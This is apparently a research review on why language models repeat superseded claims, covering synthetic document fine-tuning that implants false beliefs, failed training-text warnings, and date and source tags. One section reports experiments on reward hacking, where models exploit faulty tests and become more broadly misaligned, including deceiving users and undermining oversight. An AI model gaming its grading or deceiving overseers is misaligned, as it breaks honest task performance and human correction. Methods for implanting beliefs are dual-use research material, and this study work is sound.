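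Inferring the date from a prompt's style probably makes a model much less likely to repeat superseded claims in a long working session full of recent papers and model names, but helps very little with a short question. To measure this, researchers could put the same undated question into prompts with 2022 vocabulary and prompts with 2026 vocabulary, and count how often the answer changes.

### Later training that rewards correct answers

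After pretraining, developers train the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that this training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Chat models also do substantially better on TruthfulQA than base models of similar general ability.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reviews evidence that this training mostly reweights what the base model already does. This is a minor obstacle here, because the undated model in the worked example already denies the claim in 27.5% of its answers. The harder requirement is a grader who knows that the claim has been refuted. If the answer key predates the refutation, the same training strengthens the outdated answer.

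The usual way of scoring tests makes this worse. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 55% sure that a claim stands maximizes its expected score by asserting it without qualification. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

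Later training should therefore correct the famous cases, which graders know about, and leave most of the obscure ones uncorrected. One could test this by comparing a base model with its finished version on a list of superseded alignment claims, only some of which the graders had covered. If the finished model improved on the claims they had not covered too, it would have learned something more general than a list of corrections.

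### Noticing that two documents conflict

The pretraining loss does not require a model to detect that two papers disagree or work out which is right, though a capable model might do both. The two papers usually appear far apart in training, and the model can predict each of them well without resolving the disagreement.

Models give some documents more weight than others, but not necessarily the right ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model preferred facts from newspaper-style text over facts from social-media-style text in 60.7% of cases. It also came to prefer invented newspapers that agreed with most of the other training data. Both preferences are sensible in general but unhelpful for superseded claims, because most documents may be outdated and alignment researchers often publish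 their first doubts as informal forum posts.

Reasoning at answer time is more promising. The refutation of contrast-consistent search is a few lines of algebra, so a strong model that can reproduce the formula could find the flaw even if the 2023 paper was not in its training data. For direct questions about arguments like this one, reasoning may solve most of the problem. It helps less when the refutation is an experiment, because the model has to recall the result or run the experiment again.

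The model also needs a cue to start checking, which a direct question provides but a request to plan a project doesn't. An experiment could test this by giving a model both kinds of request, with and without time to reason, and recording how often it raises the objection.

### Old claims retold as history

Later papers still mention refuted claims in their introductions and reviews of earlier work, and this can help or hurt depending on how the writers present the claims.

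Suppose that the corpus in the worked example gains 20 more documents from 2026 that mention the claim only as background. If all 20 add that it was later refuted, the share of 2026 documents asserting it falls from 20% to 12%, and the share of the whole corpus falls from 72.5% to 62%. If all 20 report the original finding without the refutation, the 2026 share rises to 52% and the overall share to 76%. Given the date 2026, a model would then assert the claim slightly more often than not. The 2026 paper by Armstrong and colleagues is an example of this second kind of document, since it credits contrast-consistent search with finding a truth direction and doesn't cite the challenge.

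An ideal predictor would also keep "in 2022, researchers argued that" attached to the claim and repeat the claim only where people were discussing history. To study whether real models keep such a qualification attached, researchers have trained models on false claims with warnings. Measuring how often later papers mention a refutation is much easier. For contrast-consistent search, someone could collect the papers from 2024 onwards that cite the 2022 method and count how many also cite the 2023 challenge.

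## Experiments that train models on false claims, with and without warnings

Researchers can get a model to treat a false claim as true by fine-tuning it on a few thousand documents that take the claim for granted, and a warning at the top of every document usually doesn't prevent this. In this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, one language model writes the documents and another is trained on them. Because the researchers choose every document about the claim, they can change one thing at a time, such as the number of documents or the wording of a warning, and see how the trained model's answers change.

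### Implanting a claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true, such as one where bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then listed the kinds of document that the described world would contain, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The text for one claim cost about $80. The team mixed it with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture once.

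The claims came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the model knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The real events, but no general knowledge that rules the claim out |
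| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

Few superseded alignment claims would count as egregious. Anthropic's former aim of explaining networks completely resembles the first two grades, because only news of the change contradicts it. The refuted argument for contrast-consistent search is closer to the subtle grade, because a reader has to work through the algebra to find the flaw.

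### What the trained models did

In these experiments, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Repeating the claim when asked is weak evidence of belief, so the team also set tasks in which the claim mattered only indirectly. They asked the model trained on false claims about cake baking to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models regularly used the false claims in such tasks, though they used egregious ones less often. Drafting a research plan would be a similar test for an alignment research assistant.

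Most of the beliefs also survived three kinds of challenge, though the egregious ones were again the weakest. The team told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that asserted the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Some models defended the claim with details from the invented world. Results could also differ between tests. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. An assistant could treat a refuted alignment paper just as inconsistently.

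Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and prompted it to think critically about contradictions. Its belief in the claims didn't fall with longer reasoning, and it reversed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on the implanted 450°F. This counts against relying on a model to reason its way out of a superseded claim, even when the refutation is only a few lines of algebra. But the experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because beyond that Qwen only repeated itself, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

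For comparison, the team put each false claim in the prompt of a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned on it, with instructions written to be as convincing as possible. This model used the claim in tasks about as readily as the fine-tuned models did, but often dropped it when challenged. It should therefore be easier to argue a model out of an outdated claim if the claim comes from a paper that a search system added to the prompt than if the model learned it in training.

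Finally, the team trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on general-knowledge questions, then applied them to the implanted claims. For all but the most egregious claims, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama and searched for any simple internal difference between them. Probes could then pick out most of the false claims, but none of those dated after the cutoff and only two of the five dated before it. The successful probes may have detected something other than disbelief, since the generated documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. A developer probing a model for superseded claims would have the most trouble finding the plausible ones.

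### How much text it takes

The team repeated the training with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models typically began to believe the false claims between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, they strongly favoured the subtle and before-cutoff claims on direct questions. More text continued to increase belief in the egregious claims, and belief as measured by the hardest test, in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false worlds and has to pick the real one.

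When the team repeated fewer distinct documents more often, keeping the total amount of training fixed, the model's belief in the more plausible claims hardly fell. Only belief in the egregious claims fell noticeably. With 2,000 distinct documents, each of which the model would see about 20 times, belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%.

Variety in the documents matters more for whether a model applies a claim. In another comparison, the team kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single description. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the claim in related tasks. Alignment writing about a popular claim is varied, since it includes the original paper, forum summaries,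 follow-up experiments and research proposals. A claim that appears only in one paper and a few near-copies of its abstract might produce a model that can repeat the claim but doesn't apply it.

The best predictor of success was how plausible the claim was to the model before this training. Llama's ratings of each claim from 1 to 10 were a rather poor measure of this. A better measure was the probability the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions before this training. It predicted belief after training with an r² near 0.6 on most tests, so it accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims. Superseded claims should score high on this measure, because the model's earlier training data often included many documents that assert them.

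Larger models believed the implanted claims at least as much as smaller ones did. The team tested this with six claims in open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, where the effect was strongest in the largest model. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning. If so, the same ability would help them learn any correction in the training text.

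### Whether it matters who makes the claim

People judge a claim partly by who makes it, and models might learn to do the same. Earlier research on implicit meta-learning suggested that a model can learn to absorb more from text with labels that previously marked useful text. To look for a similar effect, Slocum and colleagues had a model rewrite the 40,000 documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known real people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third named no one with any standing. The choice of source made no difference to belief in the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

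In every version of this experiment, though, all the training documents about the claim supported it, so the model never had to choose between a famous laboratory and an unknown blogger. A source's standing seems to matter more when sources conflict. According to *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models that see contradictory sources in the prompt clearly prefer the more credible one, even when they have the option of not answering. The preference for newspaper-style text that Li and colleagues found arose in fine-tuning. The result from Slocum and colleagues therefore shows that a model can learn an uncontested claim from an obscure author, but not that models ignore sources when a paper and its rebuttal are both in the training data.

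### Warnings in the training text

Marking each superseded claim as false would be enough if models learned from warnings as careful readers do. Slocum and colleagues tried several kinds of marking on documents or conversations that otherwise supported the marked claim.

The first warning was a short notice at the top of every document, stating that the document was synthetic and had been put into the training data to make models believe something false. The second added a longer preamble that summarised the false description and identified the untrue parts. Both warnings lowered belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous notice, which announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

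When shown the marked documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and recognised that the documents were false. The experiment can't show whether they didn't use this ability during training or used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

The team also trained models on conversations between a user and an assistant instead of documents. A notice in the user's message or the assistant's reply again affected only the egregious claims. An instruction at the start of each conversation did work. It described the false world, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. The assistant's replies still asserted the claim, but when the researchers removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model didn't believe the claim at all.

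| Marking in the training text | Plausible false claims | Egregious false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Short notice on each document | Little or no effect | Belief fell |
| Longer preamble naming the false parts | Little or no effect | Belief fell |
| Notice in a conversation | No effect | Belief fell |
| Instruction to pretend, on each document | Belief fell substantially on the hardest test | No belief |
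| Instruction to pretend, in conversations | No belief | No belief |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction worked because the model learned the claim as part of a role, separately from its answers outside that role. The chat format seems to have helped, since the same instruction applied to documents completely prevented only the egregious beliefs.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains synthetic document fine-tuning, then implanted false claims as usual. This general knowledge of the method did not reduce the model's belief in the claims either. By analogy, a model trained on many essays about outdated results in alignment research may still treat a particular outdated result as current.

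### Why a retraction notice resembles the warnings that failed

A brief notice at the top of a withdrawn paper is like the short warning, and a notice that explains which experiment failed is like the longer preamble. Neither notice includes an instruction to treat the rest of the paper as a role.

The training objective helps to explain why such a notice can fail. For each word of the paper, the model's penalty is

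−log p̂(word | notice, earlier words)

The notice is part of the context, but the words the model has to predict are unchanged and still state the claim. A model that has learned the claim predicts those words better, with or without the notice, so training still rewards learning it. Ideally, the model would also learn that the claim belongs only after such a notice. The formula doesn't require this, because it doesn't measure what the model would say about the claim in a document with no notice.

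Real retraction notices could work better or worse than the experimental warnings. Slocum and colleagues put a warning on every document that supported the claim, whereas a journal marks only the retracted paper and leaves later papers that cite it unchanged. But models have probably seen many real retraction notices, along with articles that explain what went wrong. A familiar notice might influence a model more than a strange announcement about fake training data, and the articles would state the correction directly. The experiment didn't test the effect of familiar notices or of such articles.

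The difference between plausible and egregious claims may also matter for superseded claims, because a warning seems to have helped only when the model already had strong reasons to doubt the claim. The model's other knowledge often supports a superseded claim, since careful papers once argued for it and other papers built on it. A notice only that a result no longer holds gives the model no competing account to learn. Explaining what replaced the result, and why, at least adds some text where the new claim is the correct prediction.

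### False facts supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to believe any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. For each of thousands of false facts, they generated documents that treated it as true. They put a tag stating the fact before each document and trained the model to predict the document. Then they put false facts that the model had not been trained on in the tag and asked it questions about them.

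The model acted on such a fact without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Before training, when it went along with a fact, it almost always said where the fact came from. In one sample answer, the trained model invented authorities to support the false fact and dismissed the true account as outdated. A tool for reading the model's internal states found words such as "false" and "wrong" no more often when the model recalled false facts than when it recalled true ones.

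An ordinary model tends to say "the provided document states", which lets users of a literature search assistant see that a claim comes from a particular paper and check the date. Fine-tuning can remove this habit, and a developer might do so by accident when training an assistant to write fluent answers from retrieved papers. The resulting beliefs were still weaker than those from fine-tuning on a single fact, particularly when a user pushed back. The model also continued to attribute the fact to the prompt more often for events after the training cutoff.

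Sutradhar and Roger also found that text placed before a document can sometimes limit a model's belief in a claim to contexts where that text appears. While choosing their settings, they compared three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights. At the lowest rate, the model believed the false facts only when the tag was present. At the two higher rates, it also believed them without the tag. Perhaps the tag worked at the low rate because it stated the fact in full, so the model could copy it from the context instead of storing it in the weights. But the longer preamble that Slocum and colleagues tested also summarised the false claim, and it failed. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including model size and the number of documents per claim (a few hundred against 40,000), so the failure of one kind of notice at one setting doesn't show that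 all labels would fail.

### Fine-tuning can make a subject intrude elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on documents about one subject also makes it bring up that subject where it doesn't belong. One of the false claims concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In the example that Slocum and colleagues give, the model mentions Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in health-care policy. When the team told trained models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the subject of the implanted claim. But they did so about as often when told the information was true, so they were probably naming whatever was most prominent.

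This prominence is also visible inside models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations on the first few words of random web text before and after fine-tuning. The differences alone revealed the subject of the training. An AI investigator that could see them was more than 30 times as successful at identifying specific details of the training as one that could only chat with the models. The researchers suspect the traces come from a form of overfitting that occurs because all the training documents have something in common.

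Mixing in unrelated text removes most of this effect. Slocum and colleagues also began each document with a short tag, which they excluded from the loss. The model learned to raise the subject mainly after the tag, so the subject came up less often in ordinary conversations, but the model still believed the claim when asked about it. A prefix can therefore control when a model brings up a claim without controlling whether it believes the claim, which may be part of why the warnings failed.

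Making a claim less prominent is a drawback for researchers who want models to act on it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that their group's models at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, often recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it while doing a task. The fact became more available when the group dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the ordinary web text, and when they wrote documents closer to the task. For example, a fact about European regulators' software preferences might not surface when a model edits a particular kind of code unless the training documents discuss that kind of code.

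Both problems could affect an alignment assistant. A model fine-tuned only on alignment posts might steer unrelated conversations towards alignment, although a corpus that covers hundreds of claims should make each one less prominent than in these experiments. But an old claim is most likely to appear when the assistant designs an alignment experiment, because that task closely resembles its training text.

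Training on false claims can also damage a model's other abilities. Sutradhar and Roger found that models fine-tuned on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones, though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Højmark and Scheurer found that general performance dropped in some of their models, and one model trailed off into gibberish in 2 to 10% of its answers. A developer who fine-tunes an assistant on a narrow corpus should therefore test its general abilities as well as its knowledge of the field.

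### A new view can sit on top of an old one

In the experiment closest to alignment research, Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) tried to replace the association models have between reward hacking and bad behaviour in general. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned more broadly, for example by deceiving users or undermining oversight. One explanation is that ordinary text has taught them this association.

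The researchers generated about 56,000 documents with a different view, that reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses and is compatible with being aligned. After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably and defended the new view in debate. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating. If the new view had replaced the old association, the model should have learned to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways.

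Cheating models trained on the documents became more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen them, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment across separate training runs, against 0.25 to 0.36. Telling the model in the prompt during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable did prevent most of the misalignment. Generated documents could also influence later training when they didn't have to overcome an existing association. After training on about 19,000 documents linking reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions.

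This suggests that an assistant could learn to state the correction to a superseded claim while the old claim still affected what it learned from later training. Testing only whether the assistant can state the correction would miss this. The evidence is limited to one model and one set of programming problems, and the old association wasn't a refuted research result. Jose and Stastny also suspect that their documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, and there is no obvious reason why a document explaining a failed proof would have a similar effect.

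### From invented claims to alignment corpora

The numbers from these experiments don't transfer directly to real alignment writing. The StampyAI dataset has about 14,000 documents, so 2,000 documents supporting one claim would be a seventh of it. Hardly any alignment claim gets that much attention. Training on the dataset once would probably not implant a claim that was absent from the model's earlier training.

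But 2,000 isn't a fixed minimum. A long research paper can contain as much text as 20 of the generated documents, although most of it won't repeat the main claim. Developers can also train on a small collection many times, and Højmark and Scheurer often got the best results from three passes instead of one. In some settings, far less text is enough. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on short, direct statements about 52 simple facts. When all the statements were false, the models' preferences began to shift after only about 100,000 tokens.

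After pretraining, an assistant often already assigns a high probability to a superseded claim, so fine-tuning on an alignment corpus only needs to preserve or raise that probability.

The biggest difference is that real corpora contain disagreement, whereas in the main experiments every generated document about a claim supported it. Slocum and colleagues found that this consistency contributed more to belief than the documents' realism did. Churina and colleagues mixed true and false statements in different proportions. Their models gave the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases when 10% of the statements were false, 27 to 33% when half were, and over 55% when at least 90% were. The true statements therefore gave considerable protection, even when false ones were just as common.

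Those models, however, had already learned in pretraining that Paris is the capital of France, and the false statements had to overcome that knowledge. Krestnikov's small models started with no knowledge, and they split almost evenly between a correct solution and a consistent false one. With a superseded claim, the old view may have the advantage. If the results from Churina and colleagues held in reverse, a corpus in which one document in ten stated the correction would change fewer than one answer in ten. This is only an analogy, since the model may have known those simple facts much more firmly than it knows any alignment result.

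A model that trains on both views can also retain both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, models that had learned two versions of a fact grew steadily more confident through most of their layers, then less certain in the last few, where the competing answers emerged. A small change in the question might then determine which version the model gives. Before fine-tuning a model, developers could write a multiple-choice question for each superseded claim and record the probability the model assigns to the outdated answer. A bare warning would be least likely to be enough for the claims where that probability is highest.

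## Experiments with dates and source labels in training text

Date and source labels in training text can help a model match facts to years and change how much it learns from a document, but most effects so far are modest. A label gives only the text's origin and doesn't state that a claim is false, as a warning does. The model has to learn from other documents what that origin implies.

### Putting the year before each text

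The simplest date tag is a short prefix such as "year: 2014". In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) added one to news articles from 2010 to 2018 and trained Google's T5 models on them. T5 fills gaps in text, so they trained it to restore a name or date removed from each sentence. For comparison, they trained one model on the same articles without the prefix, and nine models on one year each.

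The TempLAMA test contains 50,310 fill-in statements whose answers depend on the year. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ...", the answer is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The F1 score measures how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and a perfect score is 100.

| Training | F1, 2010–2018 | F1, 2019–2020 | F1, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
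| A separate model for each year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Year before each text | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |

The tag raised the overall score by 1.6 points. This is small compared with the worked example, where the date cut the ideal predictor's support for the old claim from 72.5% to 20%. One likely reason is that the T5 models hadn't learned many of the facts for any year, and a date can't help with those. The gain also varied with model size, from zero for the smallest model (110 million parameters) to 2.1 points for the largest (11 billion).

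The undated model often gave whichever answer was most prominent across the whole period. It named Janet Yellen as chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2019, while the model with date tags correctly named Jerome Powell. An assistant that repeats a well-known alignment claim after it has been refuted would make a similar mistake.

No model could predict changes after its training data ended, so the better scores for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same. But the model with date tags was better at identifying which facts were likely to change. As the team moved the year in the question further into the future, the model's confidence fell faster for facts that had changed before.

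Date tags also reduced the training needed to update the model. With continued training on an even mix of 2019 and older articles, the tagged model needed only 10,000 steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000. It retained most of what it had learned about earlier years, whereas the undated model got worse on those years.

Dhingra and colleagues point out that an article's publication date isn't necessarily the date of the events it describes. Only about 4% of the sentences in their news data named a year in the period, so the tag gave the rest an approximate date that was sometimes wrong. Similarly, the tag on a new paper that retells a superseded finding would make the finding look current.

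### Tuning a trained model to a chosen year

After pretraining, developers can also change which year a model's answers reflect. For *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B's answers best matched the facts of 2019, about three years before its training cutoff.

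The team tried two main remedies. One was a prompt that included five examples with 2022 answers and ended with "as of year 2022, the answer is". The other was fine-tuning on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers and no mention of the date. They chose questions that the model already answered correctly some of the time, to bring out knowledge it had instead of teaching it new facts. On questions outside the training set, the F1 score for 2022 rose from 17.2 to 27.4 with the prompt and to 27.9 with fine-tuning.

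Fine-tuning on answers from random years didn't shift the model towards recent facts. Fine-tuning on 2022 answers also didn't help more on test questions that resembled the training questions. The model therefore seems to have learned a general preference for recent answers. This is encouraging for alignment assistants, because training on current answers to a few thousand questions might also improve their answers about claims that no one had listed.

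But the tuned model still gave many outdated answers. Its score was 55.4 when the team accepted the correct answer for any year since 2000, about twice its score for 2022. Each fact in the test had changed at least four times, while a research result is usually refuted once, if at all, so a model that expects a new office-holder every few years may not have learned to expect a refutation.

A third method trained the model to give the year of its latest knowledge before answering. This raised the 2022 score a little less, to 25.7, but would let a user see that an answer might be out of date.

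Putting today's date in the prompt may have less effect than it seems to. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the year models state with the year their grammar implies. They measured the implied year by giving models openings such as "In 2021 there" and recording the first year for which the model preferred "is" or "will" to "was". Across 13 base models, the implied year was within about ten months of the training cutoff on average.

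Changing the year in the prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. An assistant could therefore state correctly that it is 2026 and still write as if it were 2024. Including a date in the prompt is still worthwhile, because the experiment tested verb tense, not outdated claims, and the prompts in *Set the Clock* improved factual answers.

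### Training in chronological order

Developers usually shuffle documents from different years together before pretraining. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 6-billion-parameter model on web crawls in chronological order from 2018 to 2025. They compared it with a model trained on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. They trained each model on 2.5 trillion tokens.

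The two models ended with similar general ability, but the one trained in date order showed more up-to-date knowledge on a test of over 7,000 facts that change from year to year. The shuffled model did best on older facts, possibly because the crawls repeated them more often. The ordered crawls covered more years, so the comparison isn't exact, though the team compared the models only on facts up to 2024.

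The date a page was crawled also differs from the date it was written. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trains six existing models further on newer web text, and only 30 to 40% of the addresses in the crawls it uses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. A 2022 alignment post that is still online can reappear in a 2025 crawl, so a model trained in crawl order might be trained on the old claim again after its refutation.

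Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, avoided this problem by inventing 25,000 people whose employers, cities and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. They trained small models on records of these people, either shuffled or in chronological order, and with or without a year at the start of each record, such as "In 2010,". Models trained on shuffled, dated records could answer questions about any year. Models trained on the same records in chronological order answered questions about the latest facts well but did badly on earlier years, even though every record included its year.

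Their explanation shows when a date tag is worth learning. Let I be a person and an attribute, such as a particular person's employer, Y the year, and V the value, such as the employer's name. The most that knowing the year can reduce the loss is

lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(V; Y | I)

Mutual information (MI) here measures how much the year helps predict the value once the person and attribute are known. In shuffled text, records of the same person from 2005 and 2020 may appear close together with different employers, and only the year explains the difference. In chronological text, nearby records nearly always agree, so MI is close to zero and training does little to make the model rely on the year.

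A developer who wants an assistant to learn from date tags should therefore mix documents from different years during training. Chronological order is better for making the newest facts the default answer to undated questions, but it can erase older facts, which an alignment assistant also needs.

Zhao and Zhu got both by shuffling the older records and putting only those from 2021 to 2024 in chronological order. In their main experiments, models trained on records entirely in chronological order also needed 27 to 58% fewer training steps to learn a changed or new fact than models trained on shuffled records. But every record was accurate for its own year. In alignment research, the newest paper can be wrong, and neither ordering nor dating the documents would reveal that.

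Other methods separate the years completely. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a set of twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on separate periods, then uses only the parts from before or during the period of the question. These methods keep later knowledge out of answers about the past, which would be useful for finding out what people believed in 2022.

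As of late 2026, chronological training works at 6 billion parameters. *TiC-LM* (2025) is a public benchmark for continual training on 114 monthly web crawls. Tests of whether a model's facts are up to date mostly use facts about people, sports teams and organisations, whose correct values come from tables. Disputes between research papers are harder to test because someone first has to decide which paper is right.

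### Whether a model can tell when it learned something

A model might not need date tags if training left a record of when it learned each fact. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for such a record in Llama 3.2 1B. They fine-tuned it on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another, with a random string in place of each person's name. Probes on the model's activations could then distinguish strings in the first set from strings in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for strings not used to train the probes.

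After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probes were still about 63% accurate, against 50% for guessing. With some extra training on the task, a model trained on two sets in order could also output which set a string came from, with about 80% accuracy.

The researchers don't claim that models use this signal in ordinary answers, and they leave its role in conflicts between claims to future work. The signal would be a poor guide to which claims are superseded, because a model trained on shuffled data can see a refutation before the paper it refutes. The signal also reflects the amount of training. When the researchers trained on one set for 15 passes instead of 5, that set appeared more recent by the same measurement, so an old claim repeated in hundreds of documents might look newer than a refutation that appeared in only one.

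### Web addresses as source tags

A web address is the easiest source label to add, since developers usually already have it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) adds a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" to the start of each document for the first 90% of pretraining, then omits it for the last 10% so that the model also learns to work without it.

Including URLs in training text can make pretraining considerably more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full URLs did as well on standard tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model after 100 billion. Topic labels and quality scores brought no such gain. According to *Beyond URLs* (2025), only detailed labels speed up training, and combining two useful kinds adds no further benefit. A tag that contained only "arXiv" or "LessWrong" might therefore be too coarse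 to have much effect, but the StampyAI dataset has a full URL for every document.

*KoCo* (2026) uses a language model to label each document's source, content and "stability". Leaving out any one of these labels changed the average test score by less than 0.2 points. All four studies measured general performance, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to treat a claim as true when the label names a reliable source.

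### Learning which label to trust

The clearest evidence that a source label can affect what a model accepts comes from research on implicit meta-learning, in which a model learns during training which labels mark useful text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) fine-tuned the open model Pythia 2.8B in two stages. Their data included six questions about each of 4,000 famous people, such as when the person was born and what they did.

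The questions used random strings, or aliases, in place of people's names. Separate training examples, called definitions, each linked an alias to a real name. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model could not have learned either one's meaning beforehand. If the tag was "qwerty" and the alias "xyz", a definition would read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra".

In the first stage, the definitions for about 1,000 people had the reliable tag and agreed with the answers to questions about them. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". For about 1,000 other people, the definitions had the unreliable tag and named the wrong person. The alias "abc" might be defined as Socrates, while the answers about abc fitted someone else. The definitions and questions were separate examples, so the model had to connect them to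 learn which tag marked correct definitions.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. The researchers then asked questions about the new people and scored the answers as if every definition were correct. The model gave more correct answers about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first.

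The researchers call the effect "small but significant". It first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger Pythia models. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

One result doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this. When they trained the model on all the data in a single stage, it did better on definitions with the reliable tag.

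The unreliable tag also didn't stop the model from learning false information. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on people with false definitions than on people with no definition.

The label probably has its effect during training, not when the model answers. In the standard setup, probes could not recover from the model's activations which tag a person's definition had carried, so the model probably did not check the tag before answering. The researchers also measured gradients, the directions in which each example would change the weights. Gradients from definitions with the reliable tag aligned more closely with those that would improve answers about the same person, so each reliably tagged definition may teach the model more.

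### A reliable label can protect a mistake

In a further experiment, 95% of definitions with the reliable tag were true and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were false. The model absorbed the false definitions with the reliable tag more than the true definitions with the unreliable tag, applying the general rule even to the exceptions.

Using source labels to counter superseded claims has a serious drawback. Suppose a model learns from the labels that conference papers are usually more reliable than forum comments. If a conference paper makes a mistake and a forum comment is the first to point it out, the labels would help the model remember the mistake and ignore the correction. The first doubts about contrast-consistent search, for example, came from a forum.

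### Why random tags worked and famous names didn't

In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, famous names had no such effect on belief. The random tags may have worked because they were the same string in the same place every time. Famous names appeared in many forms in ordinary prose, where the surrounding words could also influence the model.

The tags also had a track record in the training data, where one appeared with useful definitions and the other with useless ones, for about 1,000 people each. Slocum and colleagues never showed their model a source that turned out to be wrong. Its only information about the famous names came from pretraining data, in which even excellent researchers sometimes make claims that later prove wrong.

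The amount of text could also explain part of the difference. Each false claim had 40,000 supporting documents, while each definition was a single short statement. If a trusted source makes each document slightly more convincing, that effect could disappear when thousands of documents lead the model to believe the claim anyway. The source could still matter for an obscure alignment claim with only a few supporting documents.

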